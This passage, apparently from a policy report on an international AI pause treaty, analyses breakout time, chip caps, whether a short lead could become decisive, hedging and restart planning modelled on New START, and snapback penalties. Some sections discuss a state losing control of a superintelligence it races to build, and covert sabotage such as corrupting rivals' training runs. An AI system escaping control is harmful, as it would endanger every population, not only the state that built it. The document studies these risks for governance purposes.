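Growing compute shortens the warning time, so the most direct remedy is to stop chips from accumulating. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The stated purpose is to prevent a stockpile that would let a party build superintelligence sooner after withdrawing. The article also requires the Council's agreement before any member receives chip-making equipment, since a factory can produce chips for many years, longer than the few years a chip stays useful.

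Such a cap would be expensive. Stanford's count of the world's AI chips plus NVIDIA's expected output for 2026 comes to about 40 million H100-equivalents. If chips last five years, maintaining that stock would take eight million a year, or about a third of what NVIDIA makes now. The cap is also optional, and either founder could block it. Drafters who want it should put a number in the treaty.

Forethought leans towards reversing Plan A by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capability rise slowly through better software. This risks leaks to secret projects, and smaller, more efficient models may reason in ways that people can't read, which would make them harder to check. But governments can add chips later if the approach fails, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had come to depend on. The AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a*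 accepts that a version limiting compute might be easier to enforce.

The argument about reversibility is persuasive, but the switch would lengthen breakout time only if software progress was slow. At the historical rate, ten years of better algorithms would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 60,000, which is more than the ten-thousandfold growth in chips that Forethought objects to.

The MIRI draft would let developers use only techniques on an approved list for any run above 10^22 FLOP, to help enforce its restrictions on research. An unfamiliar method in a reported run would be evidence of banned research. Plan A would instead have companies publish new algorithms, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector would then have a stock of finished improvements it could use immediately.

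Restricting research would put many people out of work and hold back some useful science. As a partial remedy, Scher and colleagues cite an international centre that began funding peaceful work for former Soviet nuclear scientists in 1994. Better security at the leading developers would be less disruptive. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of its research capacity. Those results depend on an estimate that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

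Lowering the training limit lengthens the warning time when a state leaves the treaty, but it also brings smaller clusters under the rules. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall below two H100s after two years. Eventually the rules would cover home computers, which governments might not be able to monitor and which Scher and colleagues think they should not monitor.

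Limits also have to change quickly enough. The MIRI draft's emergency reductions lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them, so either founder could restore the old limit by doing nothing. A safer rule would lower the limit on a fixed schedule, perhaps by a factor of three each year, unless both founders agreed to keep it unchanged. But the limit might become stricter than necessary if algorithms stopped improving, and one founder could then refuse to relax it.

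Gathering chips into fewer sites mainly helps the other parties notice a breakout and respond. The draft lets the technical body order members to consolidate further, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. But having fewer sites could help a departing state, because its chips would already be together for one large run.

Slow connections between chips would reduce that advantage. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster links than running a finished one. Inspectors could require cables adequate only for running models, so a state would have to rewire the site before it could train efficiently. The cable rule would probably hamper some legitimate work, and better distributed training could defeat it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would also resist having inspectors in their data centres,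 and the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb. A proposal published in September 2026 would apply the same idea to AI. Its limits would keep a skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years away from AI that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. The parties could reach the target in different ways, for instance by keeping a stronger model and allowing fewer chips.

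The long target leaves a margin for error. Governments would still have time to react if a limit meant to give three years gave only one, but they might not if a limit meant to give one year gave only four months.

The proposal's author thought in September that AI was only one to two years from improving itself without help, so freezing development would already miss the target. Governments would have to reduce existing AI capabilities, and the author's instinct was to destroy the weights of the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

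Deleting weights would end services that people and companies rely on, and it would be very hard to verify. A developer could keep a hidden copy, and its engineers would remember how they built the model. According to the proposal, the best openly released models are six to eight months behind the frontier, and nobody could take them back. So even perfect deletion would set a determined state back by less than a year.

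So deletion alone would probably not be enough. By the rough ranges given earlier, the United States could train a system somewhat beyond today's frontier in two to twelve months if it kept its chips. That system might still fall short of the proposal's danger level, but meeting a two-year target would probably require the country to give up a large share of its chips and be unable to replace them quickly.

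### Whether anyone could measure it

A breakout target is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs or how quickly a government in a hurry would work. Developers know most about how much their models speed up research, but they have a strong interest in the answer. A government that wanted looser limits would have reason to understate how much its models helped. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that a determined developer couldn't get around.

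An inspectorate could at least test its forecasts. It could give a team an old model and a fixed number of chips, predict how long the team would need to match a newer existing system, and then time the team. Several such trials would show whether the inspectorate tended to overestimate the time needed. They would be less informative about how long it would take to surpass the most advanced existing systems. Progress may be fastest at that stage, and the inspectorate couldn't safely run a trial of it.

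A target breakout time would therefore work better as a way of choosing limits than as a legal obligation. The Iran deal used its one-year target this way, capping centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors could count and weigh. If the deal had instead required Iran to stay a year from a bomb, the parties could have argued endlessly over whether it was complying. An AI agreement could likewise fix the number of chips, the size of training runs and the list of approved techniques, using a breakout estimate that the parties had debated beforehand. If experts' estimates ranged from four months to three years, the parties should plan for four months.

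They would also have to repeat the estimate often. In Gan's example, the response window shrinks by more than three months in the first year and by more than half within two years. At that pace, the model clause's review every two years would be too slow, so the technical body should publish a new estimate at least every six months and be able to call an early review.

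## Judging whether a short lead would be decisive

Warning time matters only if a departing state would gain something serious by building the forbidden system first. If a six-month head start brought little more than better products, the other parties could catch up at leisure. Many supporters of AI limits fear that it would bring a decisive lead, one so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. For a lead of a few months to end that way, three things have to be true:

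1. The lead grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
2. The state can turn the larger lead into military or economic power.
3. It does this before its rivals can respond.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set similar conditions. The jump in military capability would have to be extremely fast, and the new system would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. Someone who gave each of the three claims a 60% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of the conclusion at about 22%. The figure should be somewhat higher because the claims aren't independent. Very fast research would make it easier to invent weapons and harder for rivals to react.

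### Does a lead of months grow?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

A rival can then fall far behind in capability even if its lag in time stays the same. Suppose a rival stays exactly six months behind the leader in Gan's 18-month progression, which ends with AI that beats human scientists in every field. At the start, the gap between them is about 6% of the total progress. When the leader finishes, the rival has covered only 29%, so the gap is 12 times as wide. If research had sped up only because of growing compute, and not because of better AI, the rival would have covered about 55%.

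The best current evidence that AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

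In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

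There are good reasons not to extrapolate so simply. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times the old pace when METR includes models from all developers. And it covers tasks with clear right answers, which may be the part of research that is easiest for AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

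Compute and experiments could also hold research back. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree, considers what happens if coding can't get ahead of the other work in research. If that other work initially took up half of researchers' time, even instant and free coding could at most double their output. Experiments are the obvious example of such work, because they need chips and time however quickly an AI writes the code. Forecasters are unsure how much this matters. Gan cites forecasts of how long the same 18-month stretch would take. Their medians run from 9 to 18 months, but they leave a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years in some versions and 15.5 years in others.

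For a lead to grow, AI also has to help the leader more than it helps the follower. The follower gets the same help once its own models are as good, which takes a few months, though how many is uncertain. Gan's six-month lag is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that the lag is four to eight months, not on a measurement of the gap between American and Chinese models. The estimate mentioned earlier, that the best openly released models are six to eight months behind the frontier, gives a rough check, since leading Chinese developers increasingly release their models openly. It would overstate China's lag if those developers kept their best models private, and understate it if their models did better on benchmarks than in real work.

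The United States also has about seven times China's compute, so an American lead would be more likely to grow than a Chinese one. The claim that a short lead grows looks plausible, more so than a year ago. But a doubling of speed at one company is far short of the tenfold speed-up in the illustration by Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Does the lead become power?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its adversaries in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear nuclear weapons either, perhaps because it had found every submarine and mobile missile launcher or built a working missile defence.

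Only the strategic monopoly fits the definition of a decisive lead, and it would be very hard to achieve against a large arsenal. A defence that stopped 99% of warheads would still let through about 15 of the 1,550 long-range warheads New START allowed Russia to deploy, or about six of China's stockpile of a little over 600. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but is not willing to risk losing a major city in one. An American president would therefore need to trust an untested defence almost completely before acting as if Chinese missiles no longer mattered.

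Such a defence would also take time to build. Nearly two decades after leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States had only a few dozen interceptors, and they often missed in tests. A much better AI could shorten the design work, but people would still have to make, test and deploy the interceptors, sensors and satellites. Rivals could see much of this work and add warheads in the meantime, which usually costs less than intercepting them.

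Kapoor and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They accept that AI will transform society but think human and organisational change will set the pace. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years unless governments redesigned them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

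That record comes mostly from peacetime, and from institutions with good reasons to be careful. A government that believed its survival was at stake could waive many of the rules that slow a hospital down. xAI built its first large data centre in a fraction of the expected time, which shows that some long delays can be avoided. Some weapons also need very little building. A state with an AI that was good at hacking could use it the day training finished, on the chips it already had.

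Cyberattacks are therefore the quickest way to turn a short lead into power, but they would probably bring subnuclear dominance at most. A country that had lost its power grid could still launch its missiles, unless the attack also disabled its command systems. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could confuse an adversary about what was happening. But the attacker would have to be sure that this had worked everywhere at once, because a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

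Economic power would come even more slowly. An AI that could do most office work would be very valuable to the country that had it, but companies would need time to reorganise around it, and rival countries would meanwhile be improving their own systems.

The one clear historical example of a state alone with a revolutionary weapon is the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but the United States never made them and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The four-year monopoly was not decisive, partly because American leaders chose not to use it that way. Treaty drafters can't count on every government making the same choice.

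### Could rivals respond in time?

Rivals can respond by catching up or by stopping the leader. The most common way to catch up is copying, since researchers publish, change jobs and study one another's products. In Gan's model, copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. That matters over a year, but in the last three of the 18 months, when the leader covers half of the total distance, copying would close only about a quarter of the gap. A state that left an agreement in order to race would presumably also publish less, which would slow copying further.

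A rival could close the gap in capability at once by stealing the finished model's weights. Katzke and Futerman argue that sophisticated governments may be able to do this despite strict security, and point out that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bombs, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. The thief would still need chips to run the model. If China stole the best American model, it could run about a seventh as many copies as the United States, so its automated researchers would be as good as the American ones, but there would be fewer of them.

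Anyone can use openly released models, so a departing state has to get well beyond them before it has any advantage. That threshold rises as long as other developers keep releasing better models, but an agreement that stopped frontier training would also stop new releases.

Rivals could also stop the leader by force. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that they would, and call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state close to dominating the others would threaten their survival whether or not it controlled its AI, so they would disable its project first, and a state that expected this would not try to dominate. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally fire missiles at data centres. A state could bury its data centres, but that would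 take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

MAIM implies that nobody could hold a threatening lead long enough to make it decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the major AI powers and requires only a shared understanding of the situation, not a treaty.

Rivals would first have to notice the lead. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they could do so reliably. Chips and data centres are easy to watch, but better algorithms also matter and are harder to watch. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might also happen faster than intelligence agencies could confirm it. Sabotage works best before training ends, because afterwards the developer can copy the finished model to many sites.

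Governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker states but held back where retaliation would do serious damage. Israel and the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but nobody bombed North Korea, which could shell Seoul. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. An American or Chinese AI project would belong to a nuclear power that could retaliate.

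Covert sabotage is a more credible threat than missile strikes because it carries less risk of war. But corrupting one training run delays a rival by only weeks or months, so a government would have to keep doing it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore makes a decisive lead less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it becomes less effective as AI progress speeds up.

Katzke and Futerman argue that when a state races to build superintelligence, its rivals can keep up by stealing its work if their spying succeeds, and may attack if it fails. The racing state can therefore win safely only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, can't tell how close it is, or think they can win the race themselves.

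### Being ahead is not the same as finishing first

In Gan's warning-time calculations, a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen system, however slightly. The model gives a different result if success means finishing first.

In the example, both countries agree to a 36-month pause, but the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader never responds. The follower catches up after 12 months and moves ahead, but it then has nobody left to copy and must do all its own research. At the same capability and date, its research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. When the pause ends, the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone, AI that beats human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, while the follower is still far from it.

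Under Gan's equations, the follower is ahead for about 26 months but still loses. By month 36 it has covered about a fifth of the distance, as far as the leader would have got in about ten months without pausing. But the leader's compute has kept growing, so it can now do research eight times as fast as at the start, and it passes the follower in less than two months.

Whether that lead was decisive depends on what the follower could do with it during those 26 months. If it could use a moderately better AI to cripple the leader's data centres, being ahead was enough. If only the final milestone brings that kind of power, the follower gained nothing lasting by cheating. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether they fear being passed at all or only reaching the final milestone second, because guarding against the first requires much faster detection.

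The leader wins in this example mainly because the follower depends so heavily on copying. If the follower could keep up through its own research alone, it would run six months behind the leader's original schedule and reach the final milestone in month 24, a year before the leader restarted. By Gan's assumptions, keeping up this way takes half of the leader's compute, which China would have by 2040 under Plan A. The leader's comfortable win therefore shouldn't reassure anyone drafting an agreement between near equals.

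When countries start exactly level, the first to cheat is ahead on the first day, so Gan counts a breakout as decisive only once the cheating country has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in a set number of months from its start. If six months' worth is enough, no agreement can start at the monitoring cost Gan assumes. If it takes nine months' worth, an agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes twelve, until month 12.4. If only the final milestone is decisive, it lasts until month 22.8. Nobody knows which threshold is right, and changing it alone moves the result from no agreement to one that lasts almost two years.

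### Leads that states only believe in

A government does not need a decisive lead to leave an agreement. It only needs to think that it could get one, or that a rival is about to. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, show how much depends on this belief. They give a state a value of 1 for staying in an agreement that holds, and 0 for losing a race or for a catastrophe that harms everyone. Cheating pays if:

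value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning > 1

The last factor is the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race that follows. Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that a race might carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. With those values, cheating is worthwhile only if the state thinks its chance of winning is above 74%. The table gives the threshold for other values.

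| Value of winning | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 33% | more than 99% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | Never pays |

These thresholds look fairly safe, since the other side would start racing as soon as it found out. But the government estimates every number in the calculation itself, and leaders often overrate their chances. Aarne and Petrie concede that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as no better than catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone die, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than it appears in the table.

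A state can leave a treaty out of fear as easily as out of ambition. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead. If it put China's chance at 5%, it would hold back, even if China's actual programme were the same.

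Such estimates can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. A government that feared a sudden breakthrough might act before confirming its suspicion, because waiting could be fatal if it was right. It might also attack first because it expected its rival to reason the same way.

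Under the usual withdrawal clause, each state judges its own grounds for leaving, so a state could lawfully leave because it sincerely but wrongly believed that a rival was close to a decisive lead. Besides catching cheating, inspections therefore need to convince each government that the others are as far from the frontier as they claim. Inspections that did this well could prevent departures even if a lead of a few months would never have been decisive.

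### If the leader loses control

A state that left the treaty could also win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be the likely result of running automated AI research at full speed, because developers can't safely rehearse the later stages and would get only one attempt. In that case the state would have gained no lead, and its rivals would be in as much danger as it was.

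Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a state is to lose control of its own AI, but they argue that people who think a lead could be decisive should worry about this more than others. A system that could overpower every rival's armed forces could also overpower those of the state that built it. And a lead could become decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

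Competition makes governments accept more of this risk. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first nuclear test. The 10% risk in Katzke and Futerman's example is more than 30,000 times higher, but a frightened government could still find it reasonable.

Gan's model of how such a risk affects an agreement uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed run by one country has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. If two countries race, the chance rises to 80% when the first to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, for instance by shutting it down, and to 99% when both programmes run to completion.

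At odds like these, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable until 6.1 months into the pause, by which time safety research has made a race more survivable. Even then, at the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the agreement holds only until month 10.4. When the danger from racing is very high, the same danger that makes a government want an agreement also weakens its reason to carry out its threat against a party that leaves.

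## Preparing to restart if a rival leaves

A government can threaten to restart only if it still has the means to do so. A hedge is capacity that a party keeps for this purpose within the treaty's rules. Rebuilding what it gave up or froze is called reconstitution and usually takes longer. Countries have done both under earlier treaties, and the best-documented hedge is the stock of nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia kept in reserve under New START.

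### Warheads in storage

New START limited the warheads that each country deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, but not the ones in storage. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, quotes a 2010 American policy review that called the stored warheads a hedge against technical faults or "a fundamental deterioration of the security environment". Knox also sets out how many warheads each country could deploy if it used its reserves, and how long that would take:

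| Carried by | United States: now → maximum | Russia: now → maximum | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 → 780 | 200 → 586 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 970 → 1,920 | 640 → 992 | Months (about six for the US) |
| Land-based missiles | 400 → 800 | 878 → 1,254 | Years |

The United States could go from roughly 1,700 deployed warheads to 3,500, and Russia from roughly 1,700 to 2,800. The starting figures are above the treaty's cap of 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

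These are upper limits. The Federation of American Scientists expects American submarines to take 400 to 500 more warheads, about half the maximum, because fully loaded missiles would leave commanders without options for smaller strikes. Some land-based missiles would also need a new payload bus, the part that carries and releases several warheads, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026).

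As well as warheads, the United States kept launchers it could use to expand its deployed nuclear force if New START ended. It cut its deployed land-based missiles from 450 to 400 but kept all 450 silos, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. While New START was in force, each missile carried one warhead, but the Air Force still ran occasional test launches with several, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. The Air Force also says it could restore nuclear weapons to the 30 B-52 bombers that lost them under the treaty, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. New START limited such expansion mainly by capping each country at 800 launchers, including those not deployed, so that neither could suddenly deploy hundreds of spares.

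When New START expired in February 2026, each side worried about the warheads the other had in storage. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators that Russia could take warheads out of storage "very rapidly". Breaking Defense's *New START expires* (2026) reported that she wanted to keep the limits for another year to stop Russia from "sprinting away from us in an upload campaign". The day after the expiry, a senior American official told a disarmament conference that the United States also had stored warheads and could draw on them if the president ordered it. DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, gives the full speech. Later that month, the head of US Strategic Command said that nobody had yet decided whether to do so, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*.

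The United States has a larger reserve of warheads than Russia, but Knox thinks it could use up that reserve in a few years of unrestrained competition, and that the race would then depend on production. Russia may have the better production lines. In 2015 Congress ordered the government to be able to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, a year by 2030, and officials now accept that it will miss the date. According to a 2019 American assessment, Russia could process thousands of warheads a year, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity.

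A country can also hedge by keeping its laboratories running. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, it kept its weapons scientists working on simulations and experiments, and kept the Nevada test site ready to resume explosive tests within two to three years.

### Battleships after 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty and a later agreement stopped the main naval powers from starting almost any new battleships until the end of 1936. Japan gave notice that it would withdraw because it wanted a fleet as large as Britain's or America's, and it was soon designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built.

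The other powers also used the two years' notice to prepare. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to, and had one in service by the end of 1940. The United States started its first in October 1937 and commissioned it in April 1941. Japan, which had broken up the agreement, gained no head start in battleships. Its *Yamato* entered service last, in December 1941, though the comparison is a little unfair because it was a much bigger ship.

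Britain's hedge was incomplete because its armour makers had shrunk during years with few orders. Its designers were ready, but the navy had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Keeping a factory open without customers is harder than preserving designs, which costs little.

Aircraft also improved throughout the pause in battleship building, and by 1941 aircraft carriers mattered more than the new battleships. The United States had seven large carriers when it entered the war and built many more during it. That expansion is weak evidence that a treaty leads to a burst of building once it ends, since a country at war with Japan would have built carriers anyway. But the shift from battleships to carriers suggests that preserving old equipment may be the wrong way to prepare for a restart. During an AI pause, chips and ordinary software would keep improving, and a team that had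 kept its 2026 training system intact might have to rewrite much of it.

### What an AI hedge would contain

Nobody has restarted a frontier AI programme after a long pause, so the restart times below are rough judgements. Most of the longer times in the last column come from the earlier estimates of how fast a state could train a frontier system.

| Part of the hedge | Time to bring back | Time to replace if lost |
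|---|---|---|
| Data centres that run permitted models | Hours to drop customers, plus weeks of rewiring if the agreement allows only slow cables | About 5 months to refit a building, or 4 months to several years from bare ground |
| Idle data centres | Days to weeks, to test machines and replace failed parts | The same |
| Power contracts | None, if the site still has its connection | 4 years on average in the US, less if the government intervenes |
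| Stored model weights | Hours to copy | Months of training |
| Training code | Weeks, or longer if the chips have changed | Months |
| Trained teams | Days, if they still work on AI | Months to rehire, years to train |
| Safety research | None, because it never stops | Years |

Keeping a one-gigawatt data centre idle as a hedge would waste about $6 billion a year if the hardware lasts five years. The same chips can earn money by running permitted models, so governments would probably choose inference-only data centres. Like the converted B-52s, these would do permitted work but could return to prohibited work.

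Practice is harder to arrange. The Air Force could test a missile with several warheads without breaking New START, but an AI team under the MIRI draft could not rehearse a full training run. A large site would finish a run at the draft's limit in a few hours, too soon to reveal faults that appear only after weeks. So a party's first full run after a long pause would probably go worse than its engineers expected.

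Of the preparations for a restart, safety research threatens other parties least, and it makes the restart less dangerous. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose that rate so that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed run from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The size of the gain is therefore an assumption, though it is more certain that safety research reduces the danger. But some safety work also teaches people how to build stronger models, so a rival might not regard all of it as harmless.

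### Who leads after a restart

Suppose two parties have paused at the same level of capability. One secretly starts a forbidden run on day 0. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 120 days. The other party confirms the exit on day 30, prepares to restart, and then trains the same system. The result depends on how long the restart takes and how much compute the second party has:

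| Second party's compute | Restart takes 30 days | Restart takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's | Finishes on day 180, 60 days behind | Finishes on day 330, 210 days behind |
| Twice the rival's | Finishes on day 120, level | Finishes on day 270, 150 days behind |
| Seven times the rival's | Finishes on day 77, 43 days ahead | Finishes on day 227, 107 days behind |

The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. That is enough to win if restarting takes 30 days, but no amount of compute is enough if it takes 180, because the second party would begin training on day 210, three months after its rival had finished.

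A party that starts out ahead has more time to restart before its rival overtakes it, but that time shrinks with each year of the pause. In Gan's example, a leader that had only just paused could resume on day 210, about five months before its rival would catch up. Two years into the pause, a leader that resumed on day 210 would already have been overtaken about five weeks earlier. With a 30-day restart, it would resume on day 60 and still be ahead.

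All this assumes that the rival leaves in secret. If it gave 12 months' notice, the others could use the time to reconnect chips and test code, as Britain worked on its battleships in 1935 and 1936. Even a restart that took 180 days would then be finished before the rival was free to train. The model clause given earlier would allow this preparation, since it bars only the departing party from adding chips.

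### One party's hedge is another's breakout capacity

A data centre that can return to training in 30 days looks like a threat to rivals, even if its owner sees it as a precaution. Inspectors can count its chips, but they can't tell whether the owner plans to restart first or only if a rival does. Nuclear planners face the same problem, and it gets worse with more than two rivals. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators in February that New START's limits would stop the United States from responding to China's growing arsenal, Breaking Defense reported. But a reserve big enough to deter Russia and China at the same time would look excessive to each of them.

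Whether the parties should want quick restarts depends on what inspectors can see. Suppose both sides need the same time to prepare, and each would notice the other's preparations after 30 days and begin its own. The second party then finishes 30 days behind the first, whether preparation takes 30 days or 180. If building the system takes another 120 days, the first party has it after 150 days with the shorter preparation and after 300 with the longer. Slow restarts would give governments twice as long to settle the matter without putting either side further behind.

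The answer reverses if a rival can prepare in secret. It can finish its 180 days of preparation before anyone knows, while the others lose the time they take to detect its training run plus their full restart time. In that case, a party that has not prepared to restart quickly is in danger.

### Limiting the danger from hedges

Equal hedges would require the United States to give up most of its lead in compute over China, and a rival with equal compute catches up much sooner. Equal limits do look fair, though, and New START set the same ceilings for the United States and Russia. Unequal limits can cause resentment, as Japan's smaller naval quota did. If both parties can restart within a month, each is less likely to fall behind, but a race could resume that quickly.

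Declaring and inspecting hedges shortens the time it takes to notice an exit. If inspectors sealed the idle chips and noticed a broken seal within a day, the second party in the example would finish 31 days behind instead of 60, with equal compute and a 30-day restart. Without declarations, outsiders can mistake a revision of their own estimates for a real change. Kristensen and Korda's (2026) count of deployed warheads in *World nuclear forces* rose by about 100 in the year to January 2026, largely because they had revised their view of Russian deployments. They have since lost the official data that New START provided. *Life after New START* (2026) points out that the United States could now return warheads to its missiles openly and report the numbers, or say nothing. Inspection can't physically stop a party from using its hedge, though, and a government planning a breakout could expel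 the inspectors.

Under joint custody, no party could restart alone. This could work well for model weights. The parties could encrypt the weights and split the key among the United States, China and a neutral body, so that any two could unlock them. If one power left, the other could recover the weights with the neutral body's help. The scheme would fail if the departing state had kept a secret copy.

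Chips are harder to share because they sit on some country's territory. American officials faced this problem in 1946, when they proposed putting dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. They planned to spread the plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others would have plants too. For AI, this would mean equal hedges with foreign staff, who would at least raise the alarm if a government seized the chips.

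The parties could also rely on rebuilding instead of keeping ready stocks. Simulations of attacks on AI infrastructure give some idea of how long that would take, though they measure the delay in reaching superintelligence, not just construction time. Losing even 90% of a country's existing AI chips sets it back surprisingly little, because on current trends more chips are made each year than the year before. Losing the chip factories causes a peak delay almost ten times as long. Overall, the delays range from roughly one to five years, and no loss in the final year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than about three. A government can shorten the delay by giving 90% of the surviving chips to its leading developer, which nearly cancels the effect of losing both the largest data centres and the factories.

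These figures assume that countries keep building as fast as they can. Under a cap on chip production, replacements would arrive more slowly, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a state that had lost both its chips and its factories could need a decade or more to rebuild. Relying on rebuilding therefore gives the longest warning only if the factories are controlled too. It also favours whichever party can restart its factories first, much as Russia's production lines may matter more than America's larger reserve.

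A mixed approach seems better than any of these alone. Engineers can update code, practise on small models and copy weights without inspectors noticing, so an agreement gains little by banning these preparations. Rewiring a data centre for training is much easier to see. If the agreement allowed only slow cables, a rival would need weeks to rewire, and the other parties could start rewiring their own sites as soon as inspectors reported the work or lost access.

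## Agreeing the response in advance

When a party leaves, the others can restart, suppliers can stop selling it chips, and governments can impose sanctions. The remaining parties should agree on these measures when they sign, because if they start negotiating only after someone gives notice, they may use up much of their warning time before acting. The best-known attempt is the snapback in the Iran nuclear deal, a penalty agreed in advance that returned automatically unless the parties decided to stop it.

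### How snapback worked

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran. In July 2015 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which backed the nuclear deal and lifted those sanctions once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. Western governments expected that if Iran later cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the resolution let the old ones return without a new decision. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The procedure has four steps:

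1. *Notification.* Any state taking part in the deal tells the Council that it believes another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments. It needs nobody's permission.
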